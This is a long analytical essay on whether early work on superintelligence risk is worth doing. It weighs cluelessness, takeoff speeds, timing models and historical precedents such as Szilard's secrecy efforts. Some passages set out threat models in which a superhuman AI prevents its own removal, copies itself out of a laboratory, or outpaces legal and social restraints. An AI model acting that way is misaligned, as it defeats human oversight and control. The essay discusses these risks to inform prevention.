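In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman attacked consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. According to a later reply with the same title, he argues that we have no idea what the long-term results of our actions will be, and so no idea what reasons for acting consequentialism gives us. He concludes that consequentialism is not adequate, because an adequate moral theory must guide us.

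A similar argument applies to early work on the Singularity:

1. The value of early work depends on all its effects, however distant.
2. Nobody can tell whether those effects are good or bad overall, let alone how large they are.
3. So nobody has reason to think that doing the work is better than not doing it.

People who reject consequentialism face this problem too. Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

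Greaves illustrates the problem with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, and they slightly delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. They then have a different child, who does different things throughout life and has different descendants. The benefit of one safe crossing is tiny compared with the effects of these changes.

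One might hope that so many unforeseen effects would cancel out. Greaves explains why they probably won't by comparing them to a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly tosses a coin and takes one step forward or back. After *n* steps, the walker's average distance from the start is roughly

√(2*n*/π) ≈ 0.8√*n*,

which is about 8 steps after 100 tosses and 80 steps after 10,000. If the safe crossing is worth one step, the unforeseen effects will almost certainly swamp it. The chance that helping the old lady turns out better in the end is therefore close to one half.

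Greaves argues that people can still have reason to help the old lady, because they can be guided by expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that leaving her on the pavement would. In such cases, which Greaves calls simple, these possibilities cancel out in the expected value, though the actual effects will not, and only the benefit of her crossing safely remains.

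Lenman rejected this response because it relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give two possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities, depending on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half by considering red and not red, or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. People sensibly rely on something like it when they toss a coin they know nothing about and when they interpret medical trials.

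She thinks other cases, which she calls complex, are a real problem. In these, people have some reasons to think an act's unforeseeable effects tend to be better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think they tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and the effects on other people may be larger than the benefit to the children. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume they cancel out.

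An early published warning about superhuman AI may make builders more careful, but it may also backfire by attracting new builders.

To describe such cases, Greaves explores the idea that a person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a report does 10 units of good if it mainly makes builders careful and 10 units of harm if it mainly attracts new ones, and the evidence fits any probability of the good result between 40 and 60 per cent. The expected value of publishing then ranges from −2 to +2, while the value of not publishing is 0. Greaves considers a liberal rule, which permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, and a restrictive rule, which permits an act only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. Here the liberal rule permits both publishing and not publishing, and the restrictive rule forbids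 both, so neither helps the author decide.

One reply is to look for steps that do well across the whole range. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can have good reason to follow a strategy even when they cannot trace the results of each act. Keeping options open looks like such a strategy. Suppose a laboratory can give up 1 unit of value to develop a reliable way to shut its machines down, and that the shutdown would prevent 10 units of harm if it were ever needed. If the probability of needing it is between 20 and 60 per cent, the expected value of developing it is between +1 and +5, so both of Greaves's rules recommend it. If no Singularity ever comes, the laboratory loses only 1 unit.

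This calculation omits the kind of effect the objection is about. A laboratory that can shut its machines down may attempt riskier experiments. A government with the power to halt everyone's research might use it to get ahead. If one group waits in order to keep its options open, a rival can use the time to close them. Including these effects could push the bottom of the range below zero.

The reply therefore succeeds only in part. It gives people a reason to prefer steps that need few resources and are easy to undo, because less depends on judging their distant effects correctly. It does not prove that those steps are good in the long run. But the objection doesn't support stopping early work either, because doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects. Greaves thinks complex cases are everywhere, and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem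 is worse than she believes. If so, the problem applies equally to waiting and to early work.

### When competition overrides advice

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban on superhuman intelligence. Even if he was right, people may still affect when it arrives, what it is like and what protections exist by then. His argument therefore doesn't justify the much broader objection, which he did not make, that nobody's advice can make a difference.

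Vinge was also wary of how attractive claims of inevitability can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, had argued on Hanson's panel that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, but he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had paired these two claims, whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes they are. Believing in inevitability can also change what people do, since a government that thinks nobody can stop its rivals has a reason to race them.

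Bostrom developed the reply to this objection in *Existential Risks* (2002). He accepted that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He instead proposed differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. One example is Drexler's hope that cautious groups would build active shields before dangerous devices spread.

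In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the idea to the order in which superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology arrive. A superintelligence that turned out well could help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do much less to help them deal with superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance rises to 80 per cent, even though both technologies still arrive.

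However, putting superintelligence first may mean building it sooner, with less time to prepare. If the rush raises its risk from 20 to 28 per cent, the advantage of that order disappears. The argument for any particular order depends on estimates of such risks, which nobody has measured.

As Drexler argued in 2019, competition also leaves room for safer designs, but how many builders adopt one depends on what they must give up to use it. If a safer machine is 1 per cent slower, many builders might still accept it. If it is half as fast, few will accept it unless they have a large lead or their rivals agree to the same limit.

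So the reply refutes the claim that advice is useless, but competition still strongly influences whether people adopt the most expensive safeguards. People who rely on the reply also have to know which technologies are protective, which brings back the problem of cluelessness. For example, a method for checking how an AI system reasons might also help people build a more powerful one.

### Attention taken from present problems

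Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, objected to how people think about distant technologies. His *If and Then* (2007) criticised ethicists who wrote about using nanotechnology to remove human limits. He argued that they begin by supposing that some technology becomes possible, then claim that a consequence of it demands attention now, as if the supposition were established. He also argued that ethical concern is scarce, so people should not direct it to implausible futures and away from technologies that are already changing their lives.

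One of Nordmann's examples is ageing. If people could ever conquer it, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann accepted that conditional but objected when people turned it into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder.

Another example comes from a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Patients who could not move had learned to spell out words on a screen by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits (five letters) a minute in 2006. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are too few to show what pattern the growth follows, or whether it will continue. If the rate kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would reach about 170 bits (some 21 letters) a minute in 2020. If it kept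 multiplying by 20 every four years, they would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute.

Nordmann also attacked Bostrom's argument that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Bostrom had reasoned that assuming such machines were impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann thought Bostrom had turned a lack of certainty into equal odds. This criticism seems harsh, because a possibility can deserve study even when its odds are much lower than that. Nordmann preferred the response to global warming, in which people first became convinced that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it.

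A year later, Nordmann applied the objection to the Singularity itself in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. He thought that far less had changed in his own life since 1956. He also thought that societies should debate the real problems of technologies already under way. The comparison fairly challenges the view that all technology is accelerating, but it matters less to Vinge's claim, because people could build a superhuman intelligence even if medicine and transport hardly improved.

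The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that an ethics that avoided speculation would leave scientific progress without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She considered the dispute about speculation a red herring, since people should concentrate on whatever does most to maximise what is valuable. A very unlikely outcome may therefore deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected loss of 10, while an even chance of losing 10 units is an expected loss of 5. If the same effort would reduce either risk by the same proportion, it would do more good against the unlikely disaster.

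Roache's reply defeats a general rule against speculation, but it makes the choice depend on probabilities, and Nordmann's examples show how easily people misjudge them. If the chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, its expected loss is 0.1 and the present problem matters 50 times as much. Grunwald takes a middle position, allowing speculation a place in thinking about future technologies provided those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they rely on. He does not count it as applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can also raise questions about computing that nobody would otherwise ask.

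Nordmann's objection is weaker for AI than it was in 2007, because machine intelligence is now one of the present technologies he wanted ethicists to study. It still applies to someone who neglects the systems in use today to work out who will own distant galaxies. People can also prepare early without treating a possibility as a fact, by making if-then commitments. These state their condition openly and require little until it is met, unless the preparations themselves take substantial resources.

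### Too early to know, too late to change

Even people who accept all these replies have to decide when to act. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a dilemma of control: to avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, but they can rarely do both at once. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the dilemma as, in a sense, another way of stating the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the law.

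With most technologies, there is a period when people know something about the harm and can still do something about it. If a product's dangers become clear after ten years of use, and nobody can easily change it after fifteen, people have five years to act. If the same history ran 1,000 times as fast, they would have less than two days, but legislatures would work no faster.

A hard takeoff without obvious precursors could be even worse, because people might discover what the machine can do only after they have lost control of it. Governments can usually remove a dangerous product if they spend enough money and time, but once a machine is superhuman, it might be able to stop them from removing it.

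Collingridge wanted people to make reversible decisions and keep technologies flexible enough to correct, rather than rely on better forecasts to solve his dilemma. This suits a soft takeoff, in which builders could release a limited system, watch what happens and change the next one. In a hard takeoff, they may not get to build another. They would need to have a way to reverse their decision in place before they first switched the machine on, when they know least about what might go wrong. They could limit the number of computers it can use, or give somebody outside the laboratory control of its power supply, without knowing exactly what they were guarding against. But these safeguards would have to work the first time.

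## Whether to work now or wait: calculations for each scenario

People who doubt that early work is worthwhile tend to give one of two opposite reasons. Some say a hard takeoff would be over before anyone could act, so there is no point in preparing. Others say a soft takeoff would leave plenty of time, so people can deal with its problems as they come. Someone who holds both views will conclude that early work is useless in either case.

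The first objection applies only to the time during a takeoff, not the time before it. If nobody can do anything useful in the final 100 hours, then only what people did earlier can affect the result, which rules out waiting as an alternative. Early work might still not help, because the builders might ignore it or use a kind of machine it doesn't cover.

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, came close to conceding this, although he thought people should mostly wait. "Foom" is a nickname for a local intelligence explosion, in which one small team's AI system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours to months. The team finds a big improvement to the system's design, and the better system helps it find more, while other teams hardly advance. Soon the system outdoes everyone else at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving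 itself. Law, competition, social norms and politics might then fail to restrain it, so safety would depend more on whether such systems "start from safe initial designs", which somebody would have to produce beforehand.

Hanson considered foom much less likely than Yudkowsky did when the two debated it. Even without foom, intelligent machines could arrive soon and an economy run by them could grow far faster than today's. Foom also requires one initially tiny team to outpace all others, including similar teams working on similar systems.

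Hanson saw little reason for outsiders to worry yet if there is no foom. He compared future AI systems to firms, cities and nations, which are already more powerful than most individuals and, he argued, more intelligent. People mostly keep these under control without approving every action or understanding their motives in detail. People sue them, stop dealing with them, vote out their directors or form coalitions against them. Hanson asked why the same methods should not keep working for AI, and why anyone should prepare decades or centuries ahead for machines whose design nobody understands.

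The comparison is weaker than it looks because firms are made up of people, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, while an AI system may contain nobody who would do either. Hanson also admitted that each generation slowly loses control of the world to the next, and that wills and contracts have never prevented this. He thought preventing it would be very hard and perhaps not worth the trouble. Wills and contracts therefore offer little reassurance to readers who do want humans to stay in control.

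Two years later, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, an interview with the research group AI Impacts, he added that money spent now is unavailable later, when people will know more about the problem. He expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and doubted that anything large had to be coordinated in advance. One reply, in the LessWrong discussion *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, is that the signs may already have appeared. It also mentions the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who did not think foom highly likely but still considered it urgent to work on making AI systems do what people intend.

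### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what each objection has to establish. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose that early work lowers the chance of disaster by

*p·h* + *q·s·*(1 − *r*) − *b*

percentage points. Here *p* is the probability of a hard takeoff and *q* the probability of a soft one. If the takeoff is hard, early work lowers the chance of disaster by *h* points. If it is soft, early work achieves *s* points, but people working later would have achieved a share *r* of that anyway, so only the remainder counts. The last term, *b*, is the harm from backfire, averaged over all the possibilities.

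Suppose the probability of a hard takeoff is 0.2, a soft takeoff 0.5 and no Singularity 0.3. Suppose also that early work achieves 0.2 points in a hard takeoff and 1 point in a soft one, but that later workers would have achieved 80 per cent of that 1 point anyway. If early work never backfires, its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.14 points.

| Assumption | Gain from a hard takeoff | Gain from a soft takeoff | Backfire | Total |
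|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Early work is useless in a hard takeoff (*h* = 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Later workers would have achieved it all in a soft takeoff (*r* = 1) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Both of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As in the first row, with some backfire | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

If only one of the two objections is completely right, a gain can remain. The total reaches zero only if both are right or if backfire cancels the benefit, which would take 0.14 points of harm in the first row. The formula cannot be used to answer the objection from cluelessness, because it relies on estimates that the objection rules out.

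The calculation also omits cost. A gain of 0.14 percentage points means the work prevents a disaster about once in 714 tries. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the work is worth up to $140 billion, and many people would put a far higher price on human extinction. But almost any sensible project looks good compared with doing nothing. The money could instead go to fighting malaria or improving nuclear safety, or a foundation could save it to spend on the same problem later.

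Early work is harder to justify when the alternative is saving the money rather than doing nothing. Suppose the foundation saves its money until a soft takeoff begins, when the money does *k* times as much good as it would have done early. In a hard takeoff the money achieves nothing, because it hasn't been spent. The gain from waiting is 0.10 × *k* points, which exceeds the 0.14 from early work if *k* is greater than 1.4. If no Singularity comes, the foundation also still has its money. So on these figures early work is better than nothing, but it is better than waiting only if it loses little by being early.

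### Which work loses value by being early

The philosopher Toby Ord sorted work on reducing existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, by whether doing it early makes it more useful or much less useful. He did this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project.

The main reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He described someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that another danger mattered more, that policy would have been a better approach, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have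 had if done later.

If *k* is 10, waiting gains 1 point in the example, while starting now gains 0.14. For starting now to be the better choice, early research would have to lower the chance of disaster in a hard takeoff by 4.5 points, more than twenty times the reduction assumed in the example.

Other work is worth more the sooner people do it. One example is what Ord called course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction and changing it. A long effort wastes more work if it changes direction late. Skills and better-run organisations are also useful for longer if people develop them early. Growth in the money and people available can matter even more. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting others could well produce a hundred hours of later work.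 He considered it plausible that labour used for growth or course setting was worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. In the example, *k* would then be 0.1, and waiting would gain only 0.01 points.

These factors of ten are guesses. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose sight of its original values, so rapid recruitment could backfire.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, the number of steps that people have to finish one after another. Builders cannot start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth is built, however many workers they hire. Research that needs ten such one-year steps has to begin ten years before its results are needed. But the examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, which would justify starting only a little early.

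One reader of Ord's essay objected that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Concrete research also teaches things that planning does not. Ord had already accepted that some early technical work could show whether a risk was credible and earn the subject academic respect, but he valued it mainly for those effects.

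In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. Ord therefore expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He recommended putting more emphasis on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then doing more specialist research. That decade is now over, so by his reasoning the balance should have shifted towards technical work even if forecasts had not changed.

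### Preparing for the case with the least time

Ord's argument would justify a long delay if people knew when AI would arrive, but they do not. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that this uncertainty is a reason to do more technical work early and to focus it on the possibility that AI comes soon. Only people already working on the danger can do anything about it if it arrives early, whereas many others will have a chance to work on it if it arrives late.

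He compared two safety problems, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 (by 2035) and one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from then. He left out the case in which it does not arrive within 70 years, reasoning that current work probably matters less there.

The model rests on Cotton-Barratt's assumption that, when nobody knows a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Each doubling of the work raises that chance by the same amount, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra year is therefore worth about 100 times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 1,000.

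To compare a little extra work on the two problems, he multiplied three ratios:

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = relative probability × relative usefulness of present work × relative scarcity of work.

He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, that present work was 1.5 times as well suited to the early problem, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the less likely early problem is worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, mostly because so few other people will have time to contribute to the early one.

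This model ignores any effect of present work on how much others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt took the opposite extreme and assumed that work on each problem grows exponentially, so a 1 per cent increase today keeps the total 1 per cent higher from then on. An extra unit of work is then worth more on a problem that has received less work so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the early one, which makes work on the early problem 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one.

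The estimates came from five to eight people and varied widely. In the first model, using the lowest answer to each question gives a ratio of about 0.12, and using the highest gives about 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models, and concluded only that neither problem should be ignored.

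He compared arrival dates, but the point about scarcity also applies to the speed of a takeoff. A soft takeoff will attract enormous effort once it starts, while a hard one gets only the work finished beforehand. This makes each extra hour spent on hard takeoffs more valuable, provided the work achieves something, and is a reason to expect a larger *h* in the formula above.

Cotton-Barratt also suggested why people might neglect the early case. An event with a 1 per cent chance will most likely not happen, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been nearly zero. Few people want to spend twenty years preparing for something when the work will probably look foolish afterwards. If too many people announce that AI is imminent and it does not appear, they may also make it harder to draw attention to the later danger.

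Donors face the same choice, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that they should probably be spending more now. It estimated that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, had roughly $46 billion, after its funds grew by about 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. It expected philanthropic organisations including the FTX Foundation to play a crucial role, but the foundation's money came from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. A donor who waits for better information risks losing the money before spending it.

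### What people could leave to later AI

AI systems more capable than any person may later be able to work on a problem, which makes waiting more attractive. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse criticise the view that superintelligence either has harmful aims and takes over, in which case no other preparation matters, or has good aims and can solve the remaining problems itself. On that view, people would need to work early only on giving it good aims.

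MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, a large manual search today will help only until the better method arrives. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, although they want a few people to develop expertise in it. Drexler wanted preparation to start decades ahead, but he was writing when nobody could count on AI systems to do the work.

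The reasoning fails if a danger arrives before the AI that could deal with it. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage.

The case for waiting also fails if the chance to act expires. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, and Forethought expects major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some tasks also take years however good the advice is, such as negotiating a treaty or teaching officials a subject. The elected leader or chief executive in charge when superintelligence arrives will often have taken the job years earlier.

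People will accept some agreements only while they don't know who is going to win. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything after an intelligence explosion, and a rival offers it a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources instead. The expected amount is the same, but the guarantee is better because the first fifth of the resources is worth more than the last. If value grows with the square root of resources, for instance, and controlling everything is worth 1, the guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once a country has won, it has no reason to sign such an agreement. It may also have no reason to keep a promise it made earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging.

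Their argument also answers the objection that people can react to a soft takeoff as it happens. They imagine a century of technological progress in ten years, which is soft by Vinge's 2005 definition, while human thought and institutions stay at their current speed. If the last century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. His recollection cannot prove this, but it is a good reason to doubt that several years at that pace would be plenty of time.

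Several of their recommendations would take fairly little effort. Governments could change the procurement and privacy rules that keep officials from using the best AI models in sensitive work. People could also agree in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed sign, a series of modest advances might never produce a consensus that something serious was happening.

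A more debatable suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion sooner, so that it lasts longer and is less abrupt at its peak. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden improvement later. People would have more time during the takeoff but less before it, which would make it harder to finish any task that has to be done beforehand.

### Planning one step ahead

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reject both fast takeoffs and most planning for superintelligence. They expect AI to change society as deeply as electricity did, and about as slowly. Even if a new method arrives suddenly, it takes time to turn it into a useful product, to learn to use it, and to adapt firms, laws and habits.

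Their evidence is mainly historical. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they could benefit. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A chess program can improve through repeated play in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through driving because it is too dangerous to let them learn by crashing.

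On this view, people should plan about one step ahead. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict computers. The two authors expect that once people have advanced AI, they will be better able to prepare for whatever follows it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from later in 2025, extends this view to AI that improves itself, arguing that it could not overcome external limits, such as the need for permission or real-world experiments, by redesigning itself.

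But Narayanan and Kapoor do not advise waiting. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they published in 2026, gives computer security as an example. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, wrote safer browsers and got better at distributing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor propose closer screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tighter tracking of dangerous materials.

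Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They replied that such restrictions would be costly and would gain a few months at most, because other developers soon match the leading models. But they conceded that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, while a criminal who wants to attack the hospital can use one straight away.

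This brings them closer to the advocates of early work than their title suggests. Better defences against computer and biological attacks are useful even if nobody builds a superhuman machine. In the worked example, this kind of work would therefore still achieve something if there is no Singularity, which has a probability of 0.3. The authors are more worried about drastic controls, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, a harm that belongs under backfire in the formula.

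Society may also fail to react in time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming, because the work needs new laws, money and co-operation between many agencies. Even measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. If governments neglect cheap and widely supported precautions while change is slow, they seem unlikely to do better once it speeds up.

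Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Forethought mainly about where the danger arises. They hold that risks come mostly from deploying AI, so the rest of society has many chances to intervene. This argument is persuasive for a system that can affect the world only through customers, but much less so for one that could copy itself out of a laboratory, or help the laboratory's owners seize power, before anyone had bought it.

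### How likely each speed is

The calculation needs probabilities, and the available ones are mostly careful guesses. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled what happens if AI systems take over all AI research and improve AI software without more computer chips. The result depends on how much full automation initially speeds up progress, how far software can improve, and how quickly improvements become harder to find.

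The last of these determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose that software quality doubles twice each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, and that better software does proportionally more research. Each doubling in quality then takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the first four take about two and a half months. But if total research has to double twice for quality to double once, each doubling in quality takes twice as long as the one before, and the first four take 15 months.

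Davidson and Houlden gave each input a range, drew values at random many times and looked at the spread of results. They estimated a 60 per cent chance, roughly, that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates apply only if AI has already automated the research. Their estimate of the limits of software was especially speculative, since it came from interviewing people about how far efficiency might rise above that of the human brain. One of them later agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

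*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. For some questions, respondents assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of that point, and a 20 per cent chance of an explosive rise in global technological progress.

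In 2022, AI Impacts again surveyed researchers about an argument for an intelligence explosion, and 738 of the roughly 4,300 people it contacted responded. According to the argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Those answers predate ChatGPT, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

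None of these figures is the probability of a hard takeoff as Vinge defined it, a transition in 100 hours. Ten years of progress in one year would be far slower than that. "Within two years" includes takeoffs that last the full two years as well as those that last a weekend, so the median respondent in 2016 would have given a weekend takeoff less than 10 per cent. The 0.2 in the worked example therefore looks too high.

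Lowering the probability of a hard takeoff from 0.2 to 0.05 and raising that of a soft one from 0.5 to 0.65 leaves the total gain at 0.14 points, because early work adds 0.2 points in either case after subtracting what later workers would have achieved anyway. The result is more sensitive to the size of that subtraction. If later workers would have achieved 95 per cent of the benefit in a soft takeoff, the gain falls to about 0.04 points, and if they would have achieved only half, it rises to about 0.34. The higher share is plausible for a search for new drugs, but later workers may achieve nothing on a treaty that nobody will sign once the winner is known.

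## Earlier attempts to prepare for a dangerous technology

The calculations above have to assume a figure for how much early work achieves, and older technologies offer some evidence about what that figure should be. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost twelve years before the first atomic bomb and tried repeatedly to control who knew about it. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974 while they worked out how to do them safely. The Foresight Institute wrote rules for self-copying molecular machines, which nobody has built yet. Szilard and the biologists had mixed results, though people who want to prepare for advanced AI sometimes cite them as successes.

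### Szilard and the chain reaction

Szilard fled Germany in the spring of 1933 and settled in London. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, he was crossing a street that September when he realised that an element might sustain a chain reaction if it absorbed one neutron and released more than one. If every reaction sets off two more, eighty doublings turn one reaction into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

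Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, until December 1938. Katja Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that Szilard wanted to start his search with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table, and that many of his other ideas were wrong. Wellerstein called him half crank and half visionary, and saw no good reason for anyone in 1934 to think the idea would work.

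Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction and tried to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) quotes Grace's account that the British War Office refused to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in February 1936, after Szilard warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Historians disagree about what he wanted. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict the use of his work. Wellerstein thinks Szilard knew that a patent would not stop the Germans and hoped to interest the British military in paying for research. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

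In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Collingridge described the same problem 45 years later, and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. Their lack of interest may have been lucky. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not begun his search in Britain, because it might have led Germany to the bomb first.

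The main benefit of those years was that when Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939, he knew to ask whether each fission released more than one neutron on average, which a chain reaction would require. He wanted physicists to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

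On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later cable him about secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. That number was still unpublished, so Szilard and his friends tried again to keep results secret. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. At the end of March they proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals postpone printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work.

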